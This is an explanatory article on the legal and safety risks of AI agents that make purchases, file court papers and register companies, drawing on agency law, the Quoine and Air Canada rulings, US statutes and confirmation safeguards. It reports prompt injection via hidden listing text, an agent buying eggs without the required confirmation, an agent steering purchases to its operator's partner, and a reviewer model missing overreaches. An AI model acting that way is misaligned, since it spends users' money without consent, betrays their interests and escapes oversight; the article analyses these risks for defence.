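# Safety risks of giving AI agents access to paid services, legal filings and company registration

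## What it means for an AI agent to pay, file or register

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as paying a bill or filing a form, without a person carrying out each step. AI agents can now buy goods and services, prepare papers for courts and government offices, and help set up companies. These acts have legal effects, some of them on people who never dealt with the software or its user. A defendant has to answer a lawsuit no matter who drafted it, and a supplier can find that its customer is a shell company. The safety questions are therefore partly technical, about whether the software will do what its user wanted, and partly legal, about who is liable when it doesn't.

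### From advice to action

A chatbot gives advice, and a person decides what to do with it. If a parent asks for things to do with children during a school break, a chatbot writes a list, while an AI agent would book the day camps and the zoo trip. This example comes from Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. In an earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) noted that text-only systems can already do harm, for instance by defaming someone, but that the need for a human to read and act on the output reduces it. That protection is lost when the system acts directly.

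The underlying model may be the same in both cases. By itself, a language model can only take in text and produce text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary programs that run when the model writes a request in an agreed format. One tool might open a web page, and another might send an order through an API, an interface that lets one company's software take requests from another's. The result comes back to the model as text, the model writes its next request, and this repeats until the task ends.

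Besides tools, an agent needs accounts and stored credentials to get past a login page. A credential can be a password, a saved card or a key that identifies a paying customer. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, can sign in to websites through ChatGPT's password manager. Much of the trouble starts because a credential shows only that somebody gave the agent access, not that they wanted the particular thing it did next.

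Access of this kind spread fast in late 2026. On November 13, OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents make purchases that the user approves. It was at first available only to US subscribers to the Pro plan. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). On December 2, the company extended dots to the Plus plan worldwide and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. US Plus subscribers got Wallet the same day. But United Airlines said in November that it would block AI agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026).

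### Three kinds of access

When an AI agent orders a hotel room or an hour of computing time, the seller delivers and somebody owes the price. Existing US statutes on electronic contracts probably allow software to bind its user to such a purchase, according to *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF).

A legal filing of a few pages can force a stranger to spend time and money. In US federal courts, a lawsuit begins when someone files a complaint. The summons that follows must warn the defendant that if they fail to appear, the court will enter a default judgment against them without hearing their side. Both rules appear in *Title II. Commencing an Action; Service of Process, Pleadings, Motions, and Orders*.

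Courts protect themselves against careless filings mainly by requiring a signature. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (Counsel Stack, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*) requires a lawyer to sign every paper, or the party to sign "personally" if the party has no lawyer. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it serves no improper purpose such as harassment, that its legal arguments are not frivolous, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will. If the certification is false, the court can order a penalty or make the offender pay the other side's legal fees.

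Having a lawyer doesn't exempt a client who signs a court filing from Rule 11. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the Supreme Court applied the rule to a represented company whose president had signed an application for an emergency court order without a reasonable inquiry into the facts. The version of Rule 11 then in force required a sanction for a violation, whereas the current version leaves that decision to the judge. The rule applies regardless of who or what wrote the draft.

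Registering a company creates a legal entity, an organisation that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. If a bakery company rents a shop, the company owes the rent, not the baker. Delaware requires little to form a limited liability company (LLC), a simple and common type of US company. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, one or more "authorized persons" sign a certificate that gives the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of a local representative who accepts legal papers for it. The company exists from filing, unless the certificate sets a later date.

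The certificate need not name the owners, and it can be signed electronically. The state official must accept it unless it fails to conform to law, and someone who signs on another's behalf need not show proof of authority. The Act relies on the signer's honesty, since the signature counts as an oath under the penalties of perjury. Because the Act refers to persons, software can presumably fill in the form but not legally sign it, though it's hard to see how the office would notice if it did.

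Most LLC owners also want limited liability, the rule that they normally lose only what they put in. If the bakery fails with $50,000 in unpaid bills, the baker loses her investment but keeps her house. The Delaware Code's *Liability to third parties* (2023) makes the company's debts "solely" its own and protects managers as well as owners. An owner can still agree to be personally liable for a debt, for example by guaranteeing a loan. The statute also protects people only from debts that would fall on them "solely by reason of" their role, so it doesn't shield someone from liability for fraud they commit through the company.

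### Whom the act binds

Long before computers, the law of agency developed to govern business that one person does for another. A principal is the person or company for whom someone acts, like a woman who asks her neighbour to sell her car. The neighbour is the agent at law, a person with legal power to act for someone else. The standard US summary, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), describes agency as a relationship that both sides agree to, in which the agent at law acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

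Actual authority is the power that the principal has really given. If the woman says "sell it for at least $5,000", the neighbour has actual authority to take $5,200. Instructions always leave gaps, and there the authority depends on what the agent at law could reasonably have believed the principal wanted. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an assistant receives a document at 3 p.m. and is told to get it to a city 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services at $100 and $75. Nobody mentioned price, the matter was urgent and the courier was a common choice, so the assistant probably had authority to choose it. If the boss had set a limit of $100, the assistant would have exceeded that authority and would owe the extra $50.

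Apparent authority, which protects outsiders, is the power they may reasonably believe someone has because of what the principal said or did. In an example from Nolo's *apparent authority*, an employee presents a contract on company stationery. The customer may assume that the employee can sign, and the contract binds the company even if the employee had no such permission. *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Apparent authority can also continue after actual authority ends, so a firm that dismisses its buyer without telling suppliers may have to pay for the buyer's next order.

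By analogy, an AI agent that writes "I am authorised to sign" has not proved that it is, but a company that gives the agent a company email address and a purchasing account may have made it appear authorised, much as if it had handed over company stationery. Under the Restatement, a person who carelessly lets a stranger believe that a deal is being made on that person's behalf, even just by staying silent, can be liable if the stranger reasonably relies on that belief and suffers a loss.

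This is only an analogy, because an AI agent is not an agent at law. Under the Restatement, an agent must be a "person", and software can't consent to the relationship or pay the $50. Riedl and Desai stress that agency law disciplines people through lawsuits and sometimes criminal penalties, neither of which works on a program. A human or a company has to bear the loss, and for that the law needs attribution, which means treating an act done by software as the act of a particular person or company.

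Some legal scholars, including Jonathan Zittrain, want the law to take the word "agent" seriously when it describes software. Desai and Riedl call it a mistake to equate software agents with legal agents. They worry that giving software its own legal status could shield the people behind it from liability. Their position seems stronger as long as the software has no assets, since a victim would gain little from a claim against it.

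According to the Restatement, if the law requires a person to perform an act themselves, a representative's performance doesn't count. Signing a court paper appears to be such an act when the party has no lawyer.

### Four ways an act can go wrong

The most familiar risk is plain error. A newspaper columnist's shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including taxes and fees, a real case that Riedl and Desai classify under the "errant tool problem". The instructions again left a gap. "Buy eggs" implies "at a sensible price", but during an egg shortage even a careful human shopper might be unsure whether to pay a lot or go without.

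An outsider can also manipulate the agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in a page or document that an AI system treats as instructions. For example, a seller might hide a line in a product listing that tells AI agents to order ten units. Ordinary persuasion can also work. When the AI company Anthropic let its model run a shop, the model was tricked into stocking tungsten cubes and sold goods at a loss.

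An agent's own user can also misuse it, which Riedl and Desai call the "bad tool problem". The software does what its user asks, and the harm comes from its speed and scale. Their main example is political disinformation, but the problem also includes a person who uses an agent to register a hundred shell companies or file a thousand baseless complaints. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which often works, but a determined user with enough hardware and skill can run a model that was never trained to refuse.

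Finally, an AI agent may develop aims that nobody gave it while pursuing a goal that it was given. Desai and Riedl give an example from a standard AI textbook. A chess program that can perceive only the board will try to win by playing chess, but a program with the same goal and a wider reach might distract its opponent, make illegal moves or take extra computing power. An AI agent with a payment card and a sales target also has a wide reach.

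Riedl and Desai describe a problem that fits none of these neatly. A user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent is serving the company's aim instead of the user's, without any software error or trickery by a stranger. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would breach the legal duty of loyalty to the principal.

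### Undoing the act and finding someone to answer for it

The harm from an AI agent's payment, filing or registration depends mostly on whether anyone can reverse the act and whether anyone can find a person who is responsible for it.

Card purchases are fairly easy to reverse and to trace to a person. Shops take returns, card companies handle disputes, and a bank knows who holds the card. Desai and Riedl argue that people who fear rogue AI agents in commerce overlook these protections, which already support more than $1 trillion a year of US online retail between parties who never meet. The argument is convincing for ordinary shopping but weaker for services that the buyer uses up at once, such as computing time, which can't be returned. It has little bearing on courts and company registries.

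The person responsible for a court filing is easy to find in principle, because the signer must give an address, an email address and a telephone number. A filing can be only partly undone. Someone who receives a motion for sanctions under Rule 11 has 21 days to withdraw or correct the challenged filing, and doing so stops the motion from going to the judge, but the other side may already have paid a lawyer to answer the filing.

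Of the three actions, registering a company is the hardest to reverse and to trace to a person. Ending a Delaware LLC normally requires dissolving it and winding up its affairs before filing for cancellation, and until then the company can keep signing contracts and taking on debt. An outsider trying to find out who is behind the company may find only a signature and the name of its local representative on the certificate of formation. An honest signature gives them a person to start from, but if an AI agent signed with someone else's name, they may be unable to trace the company any further.

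Three checks are meant to reduce these risks. Confirmation requires a person to approve a specific action before the AI agent carries it out. A spending limit caps what the agent may pay and is enforced by a system outside the agent, so that neither a mistake nor a trick can raise it. The third is an identity check, often called "know your customer", in which banks and some registries must verify the identity of customers and owners. Delaware's provisions on signing and filing the certificate do not require one.

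## Whether an AI agent's agreement binds anyone: the Quoine and Air Canada rulings

A seller who takes an order from an AI agent needs to know whether anyone is legally bound to pay. Rulings from Singapore and Canada show how judges have approached this question for simpler software, and nearly every US state has a statute on automated contracts. The judges and the drafters of the statutes mostly had more predictable programs in mind, so their answers only partly apply to AI agents.

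### Trading at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned 13 trades that computer programs made on April 19, 2017, with nobody watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2, a trading firm, used its own software to sell ether for bitcoin. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin for one ether, but B2C2's software sold at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin, roughly 250 times as much. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which was worth some 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

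The trouble began on April 13, when Quoine changed the logins for several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the program that placed its own buy and sell orders. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders. Quoine had been making around 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with offers, and the list of open orders dwindled over the next six days. This distorted the calculations of the exchange's system, which flagged two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine as borrowers who might be unable to repay it. The system then automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

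By then the best price was B2C2's. Its software normally worked out a price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the software, had realised it would stop working if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin. The exchange did not check whether customers could afford their purchases. One of the two customers, Pulsar, had about 13.5 bitcoin, but the system committed it to paying about 3,000. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, citing a term in the exchange's conditions that made a filled order "irreversible".

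Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which applies when one party is wrong about a deal and the other knows or ought to know it. Singapore law has two versions. At common law, the contract is void if the mistake concerns one of its terms and the other side actually knew. Equity is a more flexible set of rules that judges developed to prevent unfair results. It lets a court set the contract aside if the other side merely ought to have known, but only if that side also acted unconscionably.

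Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until after they had happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The four judges in the majority chose that of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, and they reasoned that its behaviour could be traced back to what he had in mind. They counted what he, or anyone running the software, knew from the time of programming until the trades, because otherwise someone could discover a fault later and leave the software running to profit from it. The test was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit that.

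On the facts, he wasn't. The trial judge found that Boonen had set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it twice, the second time from 50 bitcoin to 10. He learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades.

The majority also thought that the customers' mistake was not the kind that could undo the trades. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange wouldn't break down. This was not a mistake about the price as a term of the contract, because both sides' programs had done what their programmers told them to do. The judges compared the customers to a buyer who accepts a seller's offer because a third person lied to him. The sale stands if the seller had nothing to do with the lie. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades, and the court left the amount of damages for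 later.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He agreed that the common law doctrine of mistake didn't apply, but would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen did see this, and at 6:15 the next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email little weight because it showed only what he thought after the trades. If anything, they took his surprise as a sign that he had not planned to exploit a breakdown.

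Mance's approach gives a fairer result in this case, but it makes automated deals less certain. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance answered that a court can refuse to undo a deal when innocent third parties would suffer, and that nobody had raised the resales as an obstacle. The majority replied, in effect, that the traders had agreed to a method of dealing that gave neither side a chance to check the terms before a trade went through.

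The majority's method is hard to apply to an AI agent. A language model can respond differently to the same request, and usually nobody has written a rule that fixes the price it will accept. It's also unclear who counts as the programmer. One company may have trained the model and another connected it to shopping tools, while the user typed the instruction. The user looks like the best candidate, since the judges also counted the knowledge of the person running the software. But someone who types "buy me a desk" has probably given no thought to the prices the model might agree to. Mance's test avoids this difficulty because it starts from the deal. The trial judge expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

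### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, involved a much smaller sum. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare in both directions, applied for the reduction six days after the death, and spent the next three months trying to get it.

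Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from one of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

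Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which means that someone with a duty to take care carelessly made a misleading statement, and another person reasonably relied on it and lost money. He did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract for the airline, but this made little practical difference here. He set the damages at the gap between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, which is about what a binding promise would have been worth.

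The ruling is good evidence that a business can't disown its own chatbot, but Air Canada defended itself poorly. It told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on its conditions of carriage without producing the relevant text. Rivers rejected that part of the defence for lack of proof, so a company that put a clear disclaimer in evidence might do better. The case also doesn't settle what happens when the software belongs to the customer and the business relies on it.

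### What US law provides for automated contracts

Customers' software falls under a US model law, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act calls such software an "electronic agent", defined as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages "without review or action by an individual". An AI agent that orders printer paper fits this definition. The drafters' official comments describe the electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so the term does not mean an agent in the legal sense.

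Under Massachusetts's version of Section 14 (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached. A program and a human can also form one. The drafters' comments explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, so a buyer can't escape a contract just by arguing that no human meant to make that particular purchase. The buyer may still have other defences, because ordinary contract law governs the terms and the effect of mistakes.

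The seller also needs section 9, on attribution, to hold a particular person to the contract. An electronic order counts as a person's if it was that person's act. According to the comments, this includes acts of the person's electronic agent, such as a company's computer that sends a purchase order in the company's name when stock runs low. The seller can prove the connection in any way, such as by showing that the order came with the right PIN or digital key. The supposed buyer can respond with evidence of forgery or hacking.

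Section 10 covers errors, and it gives people more protection against their own mistakes than against their software's. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that takes orders automatically. The shopper can cancel if the site gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, but must report it promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right in its terms and conditions, but can prevent it from arising by adding a confirmation screen. The right is of little use to someone who bought information, because the drafters regarded mere access to it as a benefit.

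If the shopper correctly asks an AI agent for 100 and the agent orders 1,000, the right to cancel does not apply, because it covers only an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. The comments treat a mistake by the software itself as a system error and leave it mostly to the general law of mistake.

One useful exception applies when the two sides agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one side followed it. That side can cancel an erroneous order that the procedure would have caught. For example, a company could agree with its regular supplier that the supplier will call before filling any order for more than 500 units. If the company then orders 1,000 by mistake and the supplier ships them without calling, the company can probably cancel. An AI agent shopping around on the web will seldom have such an agreement with a seller.

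### When an AI agent exceeds its instructions

The 1999 drafters started from the theory that software is a tool, so its acts are the user's own. The alternative is to treat an AI agent as analogous to a legal agent and ask what authority the user gave it or appeared to give it. The two theories often, but not always, lead to the same result.

Suppose a small design firm tells its AI agent to buy ten office chairs for at most $2,000, and the agent orders 100 chairs for $20,000. The order carries the firm's name and delivery address, and the furniture seller has no way to know about the limit.

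Under the tool theory, the firm has bought 100 chairs. The firm can plead mistake, but when only one party is mistaken, US courts generally grant relief only if the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An order for 100 chairs at the normal price would not look odd to a furniture seller. Even Mance's more generous test would probably not help the firm, because no reasonable seller would see a fundamental error in the order.

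Under the agency theory, the agent had actual authority to buy only ten chairs, so the seller has to show apparent authority, which depends on the firm's own conduct. If the agent used a trade account that the firm had opened and paid from for months, the seller would probably win. If the agent found the seller that morning and opened the account itself, the seller might have only the agent's assurances to rely on, and the firm might owe nothing. The seller could normally claim against a human buyer who had pretended to have authority to order, but not against software.

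The difference therefore matters most when the parties are strangers, as they often will be when an AI agent searches the whole web for the best price. The tool theory seems better in those cases because the firm chose the agent, wrote the instruction and could have given it a card with a $2,000 limit, while the seller could protect itself only by checking every order or turning AI agents away.

Still, the usual justification for the tool theory fits AI agents badly. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws reasoned in its comments that users answer for their tools because a tool has "no independent volition of its own". The drafters doubted that this would always be true. They thought AI might produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent to fit. They did not explain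 how that should affect whether the user is bound. A sounder reason to bind users is that they chose to have the software buy things and were in a better position than the seller to limit the damage.

That reason no longer applies when the seller caused the problem. If the furniture seller hid text on its page that made the agent order 100 chairs, the seller caused the mistake and knew about it, so the firm should escape the contract on either theory. If a stranger planted the text, an innocent seller has a much stronger case. The Singapore majority's comparison with a third person's lie supports this, since the sale in that comparison stood if the seller had no part in the lie.

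The firm might still get its money back through its card company under the separate rules on unauthorised payments, but that would not settle whether it owes the seller.

### The provider as the user's agent at law

The company that runs an AI agent can be an agent at law, though the software itself can't. Suppose the design firm used an AI agent on a provider's servers, and the provider stored the firm's card and sent the order. The provider would then resemble a travel agency, which books for customers on their instructions. If a court agreed, the firm might have to pay for the chairs but could recover its loss from the provider for going beyond the instructions. The provider would also owe the firm loyalty, so it could not secretly favour sellers that paid it.

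A provider would answer that it supplies a product and never agreed to act for anyone. Its terms of service will probably support this, although courts look at the actual relationship as well as what the terms call it. The argument is strong when the user runs the software on their own computer, and weaker when the provider holds the credentials, places the orders and advertises that it will do the shopping.

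There is a hint of this argument in Quoine. Mance considered that Quoine was acting on behalf of the two customers when its system bought ether for them. He found it odd that the trial had concentrated on what the customers believed, since Quoine's computer gave the instructions. He also questioned whether Quoine could have had apparent authority to commit Pulsar to paying bitcoin it didn't own, but he didn't pursue the point because nobody had argued it. The Singapore Court of Appeal noted that Quoine's terms tried to exclude its liability for users' losses. An AI provider would probably write similar terms.

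### Harm to people outside the deal

Contract law offers little help to someone who never dealt with the AI agent or its user, such as a shopkeeper who has to defend a baseless lawsuit that an agent filed. People in that position usually have to prove that someone was careless, and the obvious defense is that the AI acted on its own.

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text of AB 316 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. This rule covers the company that trained the model, the company that turned it into an agent, and the user. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* from EPIC, a privacy group.

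When the legislature acted, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) had found no example of the defence succeeding. It cited the Air Canada case as a failed attempt, relying on a news report that attributed Rivers's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline itself. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. Legislators later added a clause that lets defendants argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

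This clause leaves defendants considerable scope to contest liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that AI systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor users can foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability. A user whose AI agent did something bizarre can't argue that the AI was responsible instead of them, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, which may work nearly as well. That argument should weaken as examples of a particular failure accumulate. Even a claimant who wins may recover little if the defendant is a company with no assets whose owners have limited liability.

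The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further in one respect, because an injured person has to prove that a defect caused the damage but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive's introductory text, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, lists AI systems among the software it treats as products. The rules apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

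But the directive does little about the losses that AI agents are most likely to cause when they pay, file or register. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers damage to natural persons, so a company can't claim for its own losses. The damage must be death, injury, harm to property or loss of data, and financial loss alone doesn't count. A person could have a claim if a defective AI agent injured them by ordering the wrong medicine, or if it deleted their family photos. The directive would not compensate the design firm for its chairs or the shopkeeper for the cost of a lawyer.

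Insurance could fill some of these gaps, but many businesses' existing policies may not. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts model wording for the industry, has written standard clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to choose whether to add them to general liability policies. Even without these clauses, such policies would rarely have paid for a bad purchase, because they mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation.

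Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than initially expected. This suits a chatbot whose error rate rises over time, but the policy might not pay for a single order of 100 chairs by an agent that was otherwise as reliable as before.

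## A purchase the user did not approve: confirmation and who pays

In early 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked Operator, an AI agent OpenAI had released that January, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Fowler had not asked it to buy anything, but Operator ordered eggs through the delivery service Instacart, where he had a saved card. These were the $31.43 eggs in Riedl and Desai's example. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask before placing an order, and it conceded that the safeguard had failed.

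Proskauer imagined other ways for a purchase to go wrong. A user asks for running shoes under $100, and the agent buys a pair from the UK for £250. Another wants a hotel room for a conference in lower Manhattan, and the agent books a cheaper one in Queens. A third asks for stock in a company that isn't public, so the agent invents a ticker symbol and buys shares in whatever company uses that symbol.

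A request for confirmation would probably have stopped the egg and shoe purchases, since the user would have seen an order or a price they didn't want. It would have been less certain to stop the hotel booking, because the user would have had to read the address and know the city. Even a careful user might have approved the stock purchase if the screen showed only an official-looking ticker.

### When an AI agent stops to ask

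The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for the product, describes Operator's safeguards. The model was supposed to ask the user for approval before a significant step, such as submitting an order or sending an email. When a site required a password or a card number, the user took over the browser and typed it in. On especially sensitive sites, such as email, Operator paused if the user stopped watching. Instacart already had Fowler's card, so nobody needed to type in a number, and the only safeguard left was the requirement that the model ask for approval.

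The model asked that question because it had been trained to, so it sometimes failed to ask. OpenAI tested it on 607 tasks in which it could have done something harmful or unwanted, and it asked for confirmation about 92% of the time. At that rate, it would skip about four of every 50 confirmations a user needed.

Anthropic took a similar approach when it introduced Claude for Chrome, its browser agent, in August 2025. Users chose which websites the agent could use, and the agent was supposed to ask before buying, publishing or sharing personal data. ChatGPT Wallet also depends on the user's approval.

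If a wallet holds the card and pays only after the user taps a button, a model that forgets to ask for approval can't spend the money. But an AI agent that can also sign in to a shop with a saved card may be able to buy things without going through the wallet. It might do this without malice, because it found the shop's own checkout first.

Banks could ask customers for approval through their own systems. Bank of America believes a human should approve money leaving an account, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). An approval in the bank's app would catch a transfer even if the agent misunderstood its instructions or a malicious web page tricked it. The approval would come at the end of the process, though, when the bank knows the amount and the recipient but perhaps not what the customer asked for.

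If the AI agent writes the confirmation request, any misunderstanding it has will probably appear there too. An agent that mistakes a purchase for a reservation may ask "Shall I hold this flight?" and then buy the ticket. The user is better protected if the request shows the price, seller and refund terms taken directly from the checkout.

### Whether people read what they approve

The most useful recent figures on approvals come from programming. By default, the coding agent Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The company warned that approving so many requests leads people to stop paying close attention.

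The 93% figure doesn't prove this on its own, because most requests are presumably fine. If one request in 50 is bad, a user who catches every bad one still approves 98% of requests, while someone who never reads them approves 100%. To measure attention directly, a researcher would have to plant bad requests and count how many of them users approve.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

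Interrupting an agent when something looks wrong is a reasonable way to supervise programming, where a bad change often takes several steps and the programmer can usually restore an earlier version. It works poorly for shopping because a purchase takes a single click, and the agent may already have paid by the time the user wants to interrupt. However, shoppers may read an approval request more carefully than programmers do, because it shows a price and the money is theirs.

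Research on browser warnings helps explain why people pay less attention to frequent requests. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them the same security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images fell sharply after only the second viewing. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

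But people don't ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which are often false alarms. Users of both browsers clicked past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. This fits the view that people heed warnings that are usually right, although the warnings also differed in design.

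AI agents could therefore ask users only about costly or irreversible actions, which are rare enough for this to be practical. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took for developers' software appeared irreversible, or about one in 125.

The agent or a separate check has to recognise which actions need the user's approval, which is difficult. Claude Code's auto mode replaces many approval requests with a second AI model that reviews proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. In a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, the reviewer missed 17%. An agent that mistakes a purchase for a free reservation is also unlikely to ask for approval.

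A simpler rule for payments is to ask the user before any money leaves the account, however the agent classifies the action. The payment system can enforce this without information about the task. Users could exempt small or routine purchases, but many exempt purchases could still add up to a large bill.

Proskauer warned that built-in approvals "could start to wither away" as users want more speed and efficiency, and that people used to a tool may approve purchases without checking them. A user who carelessly approves a clear request to buy a $400 ticket will find it very hard to argue later that the purchase was unauthorised.

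### A $400 flight, bought instead of held

Suppose a woman in Chicago asks her AI agent to hold a $400 flight while she checks her dates. The agent instead buys the ticket with her saved card without asking her to confirm, and she wants her money back.

The quickest solution is a refund from the airline. For flights at least a week away, US Department of Transportation rules require airlines to let customers either hold a reservation at the quoted fare without paying or cancel it without penalty for 24 hours. Many airlines choose to allow cancellations. If hers does, she can cancel the ticket the same day without a dispute over the AI's role. But if the airline instead offers free holds, which is the service she wanted, the rule doesn't require it to refund her purchase.

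After that, her rights depend on how she paid. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* puts the usual limit on a customer's liability for unauthorised payments at $50 for a credit card and up to $500 for a debit card, if the customer notifies the bank adequately. Many banks and card networks promise to charge the customer nothing. If the payment counts as authorised, these limits don't apply and she could lose the full $400.

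#### If she paid by credit card

Regulation Z, the federal rules on consumer credit, treats the use of a card as unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder used it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The woman can argue that she authorised a hold and not a purchase, but her bank can respond in at least three ways.

One theory is that the AI agent was the cardholder's tool, so she used the card herself. The rule covers use by a "person" other than the cardholder, and software isn't a person. The same theory underlies the US statutes on automated contracts, and if a court applied it here, her claim would fail immediately.

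The bank could also argue that the agent, like a human assistant, had apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card, but only for certain flights. He charged $89,025.87 for fuel on other flights. A federal appeals court held the company liable because giving him the card made it reasonable for fuel sellers to think he could use it. Similarly, the woman gave her AI agent a card, and as far as the airline could tell, an ordinary customer was buying a ticket.

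The third answer is that she benefited, since she now has a seat on a plane. This argument seems weaker if she tried to cancel at once and never flew, and stronger if she waited a month to see whether the fare would rise.

Regulation Z also lets her dispute a charge as a billing error if she didn't accept what she bought or the seller didn't deliver it as agreed. She must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The issuer can't try to collect the disputed amount while it investigates, which can take up to 90 days. The airline will reply that it delivered the ticket as ordered. Her better argument is that she never accepted it, particularly if she cancelled within minutes. State law determines whether she did, and courts haven't settled how that law applies to AI agents.

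#### If she paid by debit card

A debit card is riskier because the $400 has already left her account. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, seems more generous at first. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. The definition doesn't mention apparent authority, so the bank can't rely on the purchase having looked authorised to the airline.

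But a large exception covers anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, password or other means of access. The official commentary to the regulation gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The consumer is fully liable unless she had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to make transfers. The woman pays $400 whether the AI agent counts as such a person or as her tool, because if it is her tool, she made the transfer herself.

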